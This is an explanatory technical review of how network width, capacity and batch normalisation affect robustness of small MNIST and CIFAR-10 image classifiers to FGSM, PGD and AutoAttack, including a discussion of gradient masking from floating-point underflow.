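# Width, capacity and batch normalisation in small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks: their effect on robustness to FGSM and PGD attacks

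## The networks, the attacks and the meaning of robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels it. In image classification, people often still read the altered picture the same way, but the change can greatly reduce a good network's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten test digits. After a one-step attack that changed each pixel's value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same network recognised 6.4%.

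Researchers disagree about whether a network's size affects its robustness to attack. Extra parameters can help a network fit brittle patterns, but they can also help it fit a smooth function, whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. Before running their own tests for *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier work and found claims on both sides. It is also unclear whether batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside many image classifiers, affects robustness. Some of the disagreement arises because experimenters enlarged networks in different ways, used different attacks and attack strengths, and defined success differently.

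### Two datasets and three kinds of network

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each is a 28 × 28 greyscale picture, so a network receives 784 numbers and has to choose among ten classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that the pictures are nearly binary, since a pixel mostly means ink or no ink. People can also still read a digit whose pixels have shifted a good deal. For these reasons, attacks on MNIST often have a budget as large as 0.3. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker who may move pixels by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

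CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, split into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each of the ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, has 6,000 images. With three colour channels, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 are about a tenth of those on MNIST.

Attacks are slow, especially on large networks, so some experimenters attack only part of the test set. Gupta and colleagues used a fixed subset of 1,000 images. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between two widths is, on its own, weak evidence of a real difference.

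The simplest network in these experiments is the multilayer perceptron, which takes the image as a flat list of numbers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces ten scores (logits), and the network predicts the class with the largest score. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The width of a perceptron is the number of units in its hidden layers.

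A convolutional network keeps the image as a grid and slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across it. Each filter produces a map of responses called a channel. Width here means the number of channels. In their MNIST experiments, Mądry and colleagues started with their smallest convolutional network, which had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all of these numbers. Four doublings give 32, 64 and 1,024, the sizes in their main MNIST network.

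A residual network is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts. Each block adds a correction to its own input,

x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l),

where x_l is what enters block l, W_l are the block's weights and F is, in the common version, two 3 × 3 convolutions with batch normalisation and a ReLU before each. The original design was thin and very deep. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, tried the opposite and multiplied the number of channels by a widening factor k. Their name for such a network, WRN-n-k, gives the number of convolutional layers first and the widening factor second.

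WRN-34-10, which recurs in the adversarial training literature, has 34 convolutional layers and ten times the original width. Its blocks form three groups with 160, 320 and 640 channels, compared with 16, 32 and 64 in the original. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as 6n + 4, where n is the number of blocks per group, so WRN-34-10 has five blocks in each group. Every block contains batch normalisation, so an experiment that widens this architecture measures the effect of width only in the presence of batch normalisation.

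### Width, depth and parameter count

Width, depth (the number of layers) and parameter count are easy to run together, because raising either of the first two raises the third. They raise it at different rates. Take a perceptron for MNIST with two hidden layers of equal width, and count only the weights on its connections:

| Connections | Width 100 | Width 200 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (784) to first hidden layer | 78,400 | 156,800 | 2 |
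| First to second hidden layer | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| Second hidden layer to output (10) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Whole network | 89,400 | 198,800 | 2.2 |

Doubling the width of the hidden layers only doubles the number of weights in the input layer, because the number of pixels is fixed, but it quadruples the number between hidden layers, where both ends double. In a narrow network most of the weights are in the input layer, so the total little more than doubles. Going from width 1,000 to 2,000 raises the total from about 1.8 million to 5.6 million, a factor of 3.1, and for very wide networks the factor approaches four.

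Convolutional layers follow the same arithmetic, with channels in place of units. Zagoruyko and Komodakis list 0.6 million parameters for their 40-layer network at k = 1, then 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million at k = 2, 4 and 8, so the count grows nearly fourfold each time k doubles. Extra blocks of the same width add parameters only in proportion to their number. Two networks can therefore have similar parameter counts but very different shapes. For example, the 40-layer network at k = 4 (WRN-40-4) has 8.9 million parameters, and a thin residual network with 1,001 layers has 10.2 million.

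How much a graph of robustness against parameter count shows depends on how the networks were scaled. Gupta and colleagues built ten sizes of each architecture by changing only the width, which rules out depth as an explanation. This does not separate the effect of width from that of parameter count, and hardly any experiment of this kind can. A network is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly, so whether a given size is over-parameterised depends on those data.

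### Budgets, norms and pixel scales

An attack needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace an image of a cat with one of a truck. The limit is usually on the size of the perturbation δ added to the original image x. The attacker may use any δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget, as long as every pixel of x + δ stays within the valid range. Size is most often measured with the l-infinity norm or the l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, so the allowed images lie in a box around x. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the allowed images lie in a ball around x.

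Budgets in the l-infinity and l2 norms cannot be compared as numbers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in l-infinity and at 0.5 in l2, both on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74, far above the l2 limit of 0.5. An attacker restricted only by that l2 limit can change a single value by half its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids.

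The strength of an attack with a given budget also depends on the pixel scale. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 on that scale becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Many training programs then standardise the inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is around 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. One standardised unit is therefore about a quarter of the full pixel range. A budget of 8/255 applied to standardised inputs allows changes of only about 2 levels out of 255, and allowing 8 levels would require a budget near 0.125.

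Some older figures cannot be converted to the raw-pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1 on preprocessed inputs with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and the network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images. That budget is a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas 8/255 on raw pixels is about an eighth. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used a whitening transform for most of their CIFAR runs, which mixes many pixels into each input value, so a box around a whitened input does not correspond to a box around the original image.

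### One step, many steps, four attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering it would make the network's answer worse. They then move every pixel by the full budget in the worse direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the true label. The attacker then clips x′ to the valid pixel range. If the loss were exactly linear around x, this perturbation would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and no other perturbation in the l-infinity box could raise it more.

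A linear score shows why small changes add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who wants to raise the score adds 0.1 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.1 wherever it is negative. Each pixel contributes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and all 784 contributions have the same sign, so the score moves by 0.784. No pixel has changed by more than 0.1. Had the attacker chosen the signs at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled and the typical shift would have been about 0.028, smaller by a factor of 28. (On a real digit, clipping would take away part of the 0.784, because a pixel already at 0 cannot go lower.)

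Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this shift as ε·m·n, with n the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight, and argued that networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem. Because n counts pixels rather than hidden units, the argument alone gives no reason to expect a wide network to be easier or harder to fool than a narrow one. Width matters only if it changes the gradient, or changes how well the gradient at x predicts the network's behaviour at nearby points.

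Real networks bend, and a single long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient at each:

x^{t+1} = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) ).

The step size is α, and Π is projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. In the l-infinity case, projection limits each pixel's change to at most ε and then clips the pixel to the valid range. In the l2 case, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a set length, and projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε. Most versions start at a random point inside the allowed region because the gradient at x itself can be misleading, and a thorough attacker repeats the run from several starting points.

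The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels each, at an l-infinity budget of 8 levels out of 255. The seven steps cover at most 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. Their harder test used twenty steps.

The choice of attack affects the measured accuracy. One of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but at that budget its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Restarts can lower it further. On MNIST, with 100 PGD steps at l-infinity 0.3 (pixels from 0 to 1), their network's accuracy was 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with twenty.

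Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many thousands of times and found that all the runs ended at similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein later tested this more widely with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them are versions of their Auto-PGD method, which starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss value has stalled. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point so far.

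The first version maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. The second maximises a loss built from differences between logits,

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the logit of the true class and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this quantity unchanged, while it can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to nothing, and with it the attack. AutoAttack runs this second version in a targeted form, steering the image in turn toward each of nine wrong classes. The third member, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

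The conjecture held up fairly well for the networks that Mądry and colleagues released. AutoAttack lowered their reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 (l-infinity, 8/255) and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST (l-infinity, 0.3). The attack that doesn't use gradients caused most of the drop on MNIST. But of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, 13 fell more than ten percentage points below their published figures.

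### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on unperturbed images small. Nothing in that objective concerns the neighbourhood of an image. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst one the attacker could make of it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over the data. In practice, the program takes a batch of training images, runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch. It runs a new attack for the next batch because the network has changed. With a seven-step attack, each update needs about eight passes through the network instead of one, which partly explains why experimenters have tested fewer widths with adversarial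 training than with ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, supports the procedure because it implies that the gradient at the true worst-case perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the outer objective. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, since ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

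Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, rewrote the objective for a single image in a way that separates two aims:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max_{δ∈S} [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ].

The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image. The second, weighted by λ, penalises any increase in the loss that an attacker can cause. At λ = 1 the clean terms cancel, leaving the min-max objective above. At λ = 0.5 the formula averages the clean and attacked losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with FGSM. TRADES, a 2019 variant that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, keeps the two-part form, but its second part measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack.

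### What robust accuracy counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Experimenters cannot try every perturbation, so they report the share still classified correctly under a particular attack. A better attack can only lower this figure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The figure has no definite meaning unless the attack, norm, budget and pixel scale are reported with it.

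Wu and colleagues noted that an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. They used the term perturbation stability for the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not they are classified correctly. Measuring it requires attacking misclassified images too, which a test of robust accuracy can skip. High stability does not guarantee high robust accuracy, since a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly stable but scores 10% on CIFAR-10, with or without an attack.

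The split matters when comparing widths because a wider network usually has better clean accuracy too. Suppose a narrow and a wide network are each tested on the same 1,000 images. The narrow network classifies 800 correctly and is stable on 600, of which 540 are correct, so its robust accuracy is 54%. The wide network classifies 900 correctly and is stable on 580, of which 560 are correct, so its robust accuracy is 56%. This gain comes entirely from clean accuracy. An attacker can change the wide network's answer on 420 images, compared with 400 for the narrow network, and 62.2% of the wide network's correct answers survive the attack, compared with 67.5% of the narrow network's.

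Summaries over several attack budgets have the same ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues plotted error rate against attack budget and compared networks by the area under the curve. Each curve starts at the error on clean images (ε = 0), so a network that is more accurate but no more robust starts with a lower error. At small budgets, that head start may account for most of the difference in area.

The possible size of this effect depends on the dataset. Stability exceeds robust accuracy by the share of images on which the network is stable but wrong, and that share cannot be larger than the clean error. For an MNIST network with 98.8% clean accuracy, the gap is at most 1.2 points, so robust accuracy and stability are nearly the same measurement. For the CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% clean accuracy, the gap can reach 12.7 points, which is easily large enough for robust accuracy to rise while stability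 falls.

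## Width experiments on ordinarily trained networks

Ordinary training does not aim for robustness, but in each of three groups of experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, published between 2017 and 2024, larger networks usually withstood attacks better than smaller ones. The gain appears mainly at small perturbation budgets. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a large ordinarily trained network still does worse than guessing at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, which some adversarially trained networks withstand well.

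### Doubling a small network

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks on clean digits, starting with 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units and doubling the width each time. As in a perceptron, the parameter count grows much faster than the width. If the convolutions keep the picture at 28 × 28, two rounds of 2 × 2 pooling leave a 7 × 7 grid for each channel. The fully connected layer of the smallest network then has 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 inputs and 196 × 64 = 12,544 weights, which are most of the network's parameters. Each doubling of the width quadruples the number of weights in this layer, so after four doublings it has 3.2 million, 256 times as many for 16 times the width.

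One CIFAR-10 experiment compared a residual network with a version whose blocks had ten times as many channels, and so about 100 times as many weights in a typical convolutional layer. After ordinary training, the wider network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. The attacks had an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Because the experiment tested only two widths, it can't show whether any gain from width levels off between them.

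Under the heading "Capacity alone helps", Mądry and colleagues reported that larger networks were more robust to one-step attacks, with a greater gain at smaller budgets. They did not claim a similar gain against PGD. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, there was very little room for one, at least up to four doublings in size, because the network of that size kept only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. An attacker can run both FGSM and PGD and keep whichever result works, so the network's true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 6.4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

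A gain against FGSM alone is hard to interpret. FGSM takes a single long step that can overshoot, so a larger network could do better because its loss surface is more curved, even if the closest adversarial example is no farther away. This is less of a concern at small budgets, where Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar adversarial examples. The gain they reported was largest at small budgets, so at least part of it probably reflects real robustness.

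In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another. Mądry and colleagues found that these perturbations worked less well as capacity grew, and that the gradients of the two networks became less correlated. Greater capacity therefore helped against a weaker attacker, one without access to the target network. This doesn't mean that a larger network's adversarial examples are farther from the original inputs, since a perturbation computed on one network may point in the wrong direction for the other.

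### Why the budget matters so much

The distance from a test image to the nearest input that the network gets wrong helps to explain why a gain can be clear at one budget and absent at another. Let d(x) be this distance for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network already gets x wrong. A perfect attacker with budget ε succeeds on every image whose d(x) is below ε, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with d(x) above ε.

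In an invented example, a narrow network's robust accuracy falls linearly from 98% on clean images to zero at ε = 0.10, and a wide network's falls linearly from 99% to zero at ε = 0.15. The wide network leads by about 4 percentage points at ε = 0.01 and by 17 at ε = 0.05 (66% against 49%), but both score zero at ε = 0.3. An experimenter who tested only at ε = 0.3 would conclude that width makes no difference, although the wide network's images are on average about 1.5 times as far from an error.

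Testing at several budgets avoids this problem, and the area under the resulting curve has a direct meaning. If R(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε and E is the largest budget in the test, then

∫₀ᴱ R(ε) dε = average of min(d(x), E).

The area under the accuracy curve equals the average distance to an error, with every distance above E counted as E. In the example, with E at 0.15 or more, this area is 0.049 for the narrow network and 0.074 for the wide one. Gupta and colleagues used the area under the error curve, which is E minus the area under the accuracy curve. A real attack may miss some adversarial examples and so overestimate the distance.

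Using a linear approximation, it is possible to see what width would have to change. Let m(x) be the logit margin of a correctly classified image. An l-infinity attacker who changes every pixel by ε lowers the margin by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, so

d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁.

For an l2 attacker, the Euclidean length of the gradient replaces the sum. If a wide network's logits are all ten times as large as a narrow one's, the margin and its gradient both grow tenfold and d(x) stays the same. Extra width therefore makes an image harder to attack only if the margin grows by a larger factor than the gradient. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average l2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, a similar measure that includes misclassified images, also increased with width in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

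### Twenty-six networks in five families

In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) repeated the capacity experiment with more networks. He trained 26 two-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. He used only clean images and trained for 10 epochs on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. He trained each network five times and averaged the results. He then attacked the networks with FGSM and with 20-step PGD in the l-infinity norm, using a step size of 2/255.

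On all three datasets, the average of clean and robust accuracy rose with the number of parameters. The relationship was closer under PGD than under FGSM. But some large networks were less robust than smaller ones, and the benefit of adding parameters eventually levelled off.

The 26 networks belong to five families, which differ in filter size, pooling and whether the first layer's filters are dilated (spread out to skip pixels). Within each family, Borji varied the number of filters and hidden units. The table gives parameter counts calculated from his layer sizes for 28 × 28 greyscale images. All five families include a network with 100 filters in each convolutional layer and 100 hidden units.

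| Family | Filters | Pooling | Smallest network | 100 filters per layer, 100 hidden units | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 × 5 | 2 × 2 | 11,000 | 414,000 | 1.6 million |
| II | 3 × 3 | none | 29,000 | 5.9 million | 8.8 million |
| III | 2 × 2 | none | 34,000 | 6.8 million | 6.8 million |
| IV | 4 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 1,400 | 323,000 | 1.3 million |
| V | 5 × 5, first layer dilated | 2 × 2 | 1,300 | 344,000 | 1.4 million |

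Networks of the same width thus differ by a factor of 21 in parameter count, mostly because of pooling. The fully connected layer has a weight from each of its inputs to each hidden unit. In family I, pooling shrinks each channel to a 4 × 4 grid before this layer, so each channel provides 16 inputs. Family II has no pooling, so each channel provides 24 × 24 = 576. The full range of parameter counts is wider than Borji's rough range of 10⁴ to 10⁶.

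A narrower network can have more parameters than a wider one. A family II network with 10 filters per layer and 20 hidden units has about 116,000 parameters, while a family I network with 50 filters per layer and 50 hidden units has about 104,000. The narrower network therefore appears farther to the right in a scatter plot of accuracy against parameter count.

Pooling and filter size might affect robustness independently of capacity. Max pooling passes on only the largest of four neighbouring responses, so the other three don't affect the output or the gradient unless one of them becomes the largest. A larger filter lets each unit combine information from more pixels. A correlation across all 26 networks mixes any such effects with those of capacity, and they may also explain some of the exceptions.

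Borji's separate curves for each family are better evidence about width, because filter size, pooling and dilation are constant within a family. On MNIST, accuracy rose with capacity in almost all cases until it reached a plateau. However, some of the gain among the smallest networks may be recovery from underfitting. Seven of the 26 networks have fewer parameters than MNIST has training images, and the smallest have only 10 hidden units. Borji also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is likely to hurt a tiny network more than a large one. At the usual rate of one half, a layer of 10 units would have about five active at each training step.

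### Clean accuracy inside the average

Another weakness of the scatter plots is that the vertical axis includes clean accuracy. Suppose a small network classifies 90% of clean images and 30% of attacked ones correctly, and a large network 98% and 26%. The averages are 60% and 62%, so the large network scores higher although its robust accuracy is lower.

The average can rise with network size even when no network is robust. If PGD reduced every network's accuracy to zero, the average would be exactly half the clean accuracy. It would still rise with size, possibly with a very strong correlation, because larger networks usually classify clean images better. The closer relationship under PGD therefore does not by itself show that capacity helps more against PGD than against FGSM.

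Borji recognised that larger networks might look robust only because they were more accurate to begin with. He therefore divided each network's accuracies by its clean accuracy, so that every network scores 1 on clean images and its score under attack is the share of clean accuracy it keeps. In the example above, the small network keeps 33% and the large one 27%, which reverses their order. In the extreme case where PGD reduces every network's accuracy to zero, all the networks score the same and the correlation disappears.

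In Borji's data, the relationship with parameter count weakened after this division but did not disappear. Clean accuracy therefore explains part of the original trend, but larger networks also tended to keep a larger share of their correct answers under attack. Borji called the check preliminary and listed separating clean from robust accuracy in very large networks as an open problem.

Dividing by clean accuracy does not make the comparison entirely fair, because the networks classify different images correctly. A large network usually gets some hard images right that a small one gets wrong. Those images are likely to lie near the decision boundary, where an attack easily succeeds, so they lower the share of the large network's correctly classified images that withstand the attack. This could make the benefit of capacity look smaller than it is. It would be fairer to compare the networks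 only on images that all of them classify correctly.

The correction makes little difference between MNIST networks that are all about 98% or 99% accurate. On CIFAR-10, where small convolutional networks make many more mistakes, the choice between raw and divided scores can change the ranking.

Borji's PGD attack takes twenty steps of 2/255, so it can move a pixel by at most 40/255, or about 0.157. A run that starts from the clean image can therefore use only about half of a 0.3 budget, which makes his PGD results more informative at small budgets. Both of his attacks also depend on the network's gradients, so neither would reveal if those gradients had become uninformative.

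### Ten widths under PGD and AutoAttack

Gupta and colleagues (2024) addressed several of these problems. They tested ten widths of each of three architectures: a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network for MNIST, and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They ran AutoAttack as well as PGD, and looked for signs that the attacks had failed.

Their main attacks used the l2 norm with five modest budgets per architecture. The largest budget for the convolutional network was 3.0, apparently on pixels from 0 to 1, or about 0.11 per pixel if spread evenly over 784 pixels. For the perceptron it was 1.5, or about 0.05 per pixel. For the residual network it was 0.30, or 0.0054 for each of 3,072 values, which is 1.4 levels out of 255. An l2 perturbation need not be spread evenly, but these averages give an idea of how much smaller the attacks are than those with an l-infinity budget of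 0.3 on MNIST, where changing every pixel by the full 0.3 gives an l2 length of 8.4.

Larger networks had lower error under PGD for all three architectures, and Gupta and colleagues described the difference as significant. Clean error also fell or stayed level as size increased, which again raises the question about clean accuracy. Gupta and colleagues had a better answer to it than Borji did, because some of their smaller networks were already close to perfect on clean images, so adding parameters improved clean accuracy little but still reduced error under attack.

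This argument is strongest on MNIST, where both networks classify almost all clean digits correctly, so a large difference in their accuracy under attack must come from a difference in stability. On CIFAR-10, the higher clean error leaves more room for other explanations. With only 1,000 test images, the evidence comes from the gap between the narrowest and widest networks rather than from differences between neighbouring widths.

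Gupta and colleagues listed 100 PGD iterations with a step size of 0.001. If each step had an l2 length of 0.001, the attack could move an input by at most 0.1, which is less than most of their budgets, and error would stop rising once the budget passed 0.1. They reported that error kept rising with the budget, so the step size probably refers to something else, such as a factor that multiplies the raw gradient. In that case the distance covered would depend on the size of the gradient, and the attack would be weaker on networks with small gradients. Wide networks that fit their training data closely may well have small loss gradients.

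AutoAttack is a useful check because it sets its step sizes automatically and does not rely on gradients alone. For all three architectures, the trends with width were similar under AutoAttack and PGD, so the benefit of width in these experiments is unlikely to come from a badly chosen step size alone.

The additional check, Indicators of Attack Failure, tests for signs that an attack isn't working, such as unusable gradients or an optimisation that stops before it has converged. None of the six indicators gave a warning. This makes hidden failures less likely, although it can't rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues repeated the PGD experiment in the l-infinity norm and presented the results as further support for the same conclusion. They also studied the question without running an attack, by estimating Lipschitz constants.

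### How the designs compare

The experiments agree on the direction of the effect but differ in the strength of their evidence. Mądry and colleagues limited their claim to one-step attacks. Borji extended it to PGD, but pooling and filter size varied along with capacity in his overall correlation. Gupta and colleagues isolated width from those features and used the most demanding attacks, at small l2 budgets. The exceptions are individual networks in Borji's collection, and no whole series of widths showed the opposite trend.

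Despite this gain, a wider network can still have very low robustness. Its adversarial examples can be farther from the original images on average and still lie well within the perturbation budgets that adversarially trained networks have to withstand. Borji concluded that extra parameters are probably not enough for full robustness and that better architectures will also be needed.

| Experiment | Networks and sizes | Attack | Budget | Effect of greater size |
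|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | Convolutional network, repeatedly doubled from 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units | FGSM | l-infinity 0.3 and smaller, pixels 0 to 1 | More robust, especially at small budgets |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Residual network and a version 10 times wider | FGSM | l-infinity 8 and smaller, pixels 0 to 255 | More robust, especially at small budgets |
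| Borji, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 | 26 two-layer convolutional networks in five families | FGSM and 20-step PGD | l-infinity, several budgets, step size 2/255 | Usually more robust up to a plateau; weaker trend after dividing by clean accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues, MNIST | Multilayer perceptron, ten widths | PGD and AutoAttack | l2 from 0.1 to 1.5, apparently on pixels 0 to 1 | More robust |
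| Gupta and colleagues, MNIST | Convolutional network, ten widths | PGD and AutoAttack | l2 from 0.3 to 3.0, apparently on pixels 0 to 1 | More robust |
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Residual network, ten widths | PGD and AutoAttack | l2 from 0.01 to 0.30, apparently on pixels 0 to 1 | More robust |

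## How failed attacks make wide networks look robust

A gradient-based attack can fail because an image has no adversarial example within the budget, or because the gradients do not lead to an example that does exist. The second case is called gradient masking. Earlier researchers had mostly found it in networks with special defences. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found it in ordinarily trained networks, and more of it in wide ones. Part of wide networks' advantage under FGSM and PGD therefore comes from the attacks missing adversarial examples that exist.

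They traced these failures to a loss close to zero, units that switch on or off as the image changes, and too few attack steps.

### A loss too small to follow

FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is almost zero when a network is very confident. With only two classes, let m be the logit margin, the true class's logit minus the other one. Then

L = log(1 + e^−m) and ∇L = −∇m / (1 + e^m).

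An attacker needs the direction −∇m, which lowers the margin m. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) affects only the gradient's length. FGSM discards the length by taking the sign of each component, and l2 attacks usually rescale the gradient to a set length. With exact arithmetic, a large margin would therefore not stop the attacker from finding this direction. But most programs store numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits.

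| Margin m | Exact loss | Exact gradient factor | Result in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | Both accurate |
| 17 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Loss exactly zero, part of the gradient missing |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | Loss and gradient both exactly zero |

The missing part at m = 17 is easiest to see when the gradient is written in the form that Croce and Hein used, with one term for each class:

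∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

Here p_i is the predicted probability of class i. To compute the probabilities, the program adds 1 and e^−17, which is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the sum rounds to exactly 1. The true class then has a probability of exactly 1, and its term in the gradient is zero. The other term remains because 32 bits can represent e^−17 on its own. The attack still raises the wrong class's logit, but its gradient no longer reflects how changes to the input affect the true class's logit. This rounding starts at a margin of about 16.6.

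The surviving term disappears at a margin m of about 104, where e^−m becomes too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. On hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero, this happens at about 87. At m = 110 the gradient is zero everywhere, so its sign is also zero and FGSM returns the original image. A program that arranges the calculation differently may lose the terms at slightly different margins.

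An image can have a large margin and still be close to an error. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every logit and every margin. The order of the logits stays the same for every input, so the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. However, a margin of 8.5, where the gradient is accurate, becomes 17, and a margin of 55 becomes 110. Ordinary training encourages this growth, because larger weights can keep reducing the loss after the network classifies all its training images correctly. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, works against it.

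Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and attacked it with FGSM at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The network's average margin was 7.20 on images where the attack succeeded and 18.73 where it failed. Perturbations computed on a second network of the same shape, trained with weight decay, reduced the first network's accuracy to 13.22%, while FGSM on its own gradients reduced it to 14.04%. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one without, so this small reversal is a sign of gradient masking.

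Their preferred fix is to compute the loss for the second most likely class instead of the true one, and change the image to lower that loss. In the two-class case the new loss is log(1 + e^m), which is about 5, 17 and 110 at the three margins in the table, and its gradient factor is close to 1 at all three. On the same network, the fix lowered accuracy from 14.04% to 3.08% under FGSM, and from 3.82% to 0.03% under PGD with an l2 budget of 1.0.

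Dividing all the logits by a constant T also helps the attack, but one constant doesn't suit every image. Accuracy under FGSM was 3.51% with T = 10 and 4.51% with T = 100. A very large T probably makes the ten probabilities so similar that the attack pushes toward all the wrong classes rather than the nearest one.

### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

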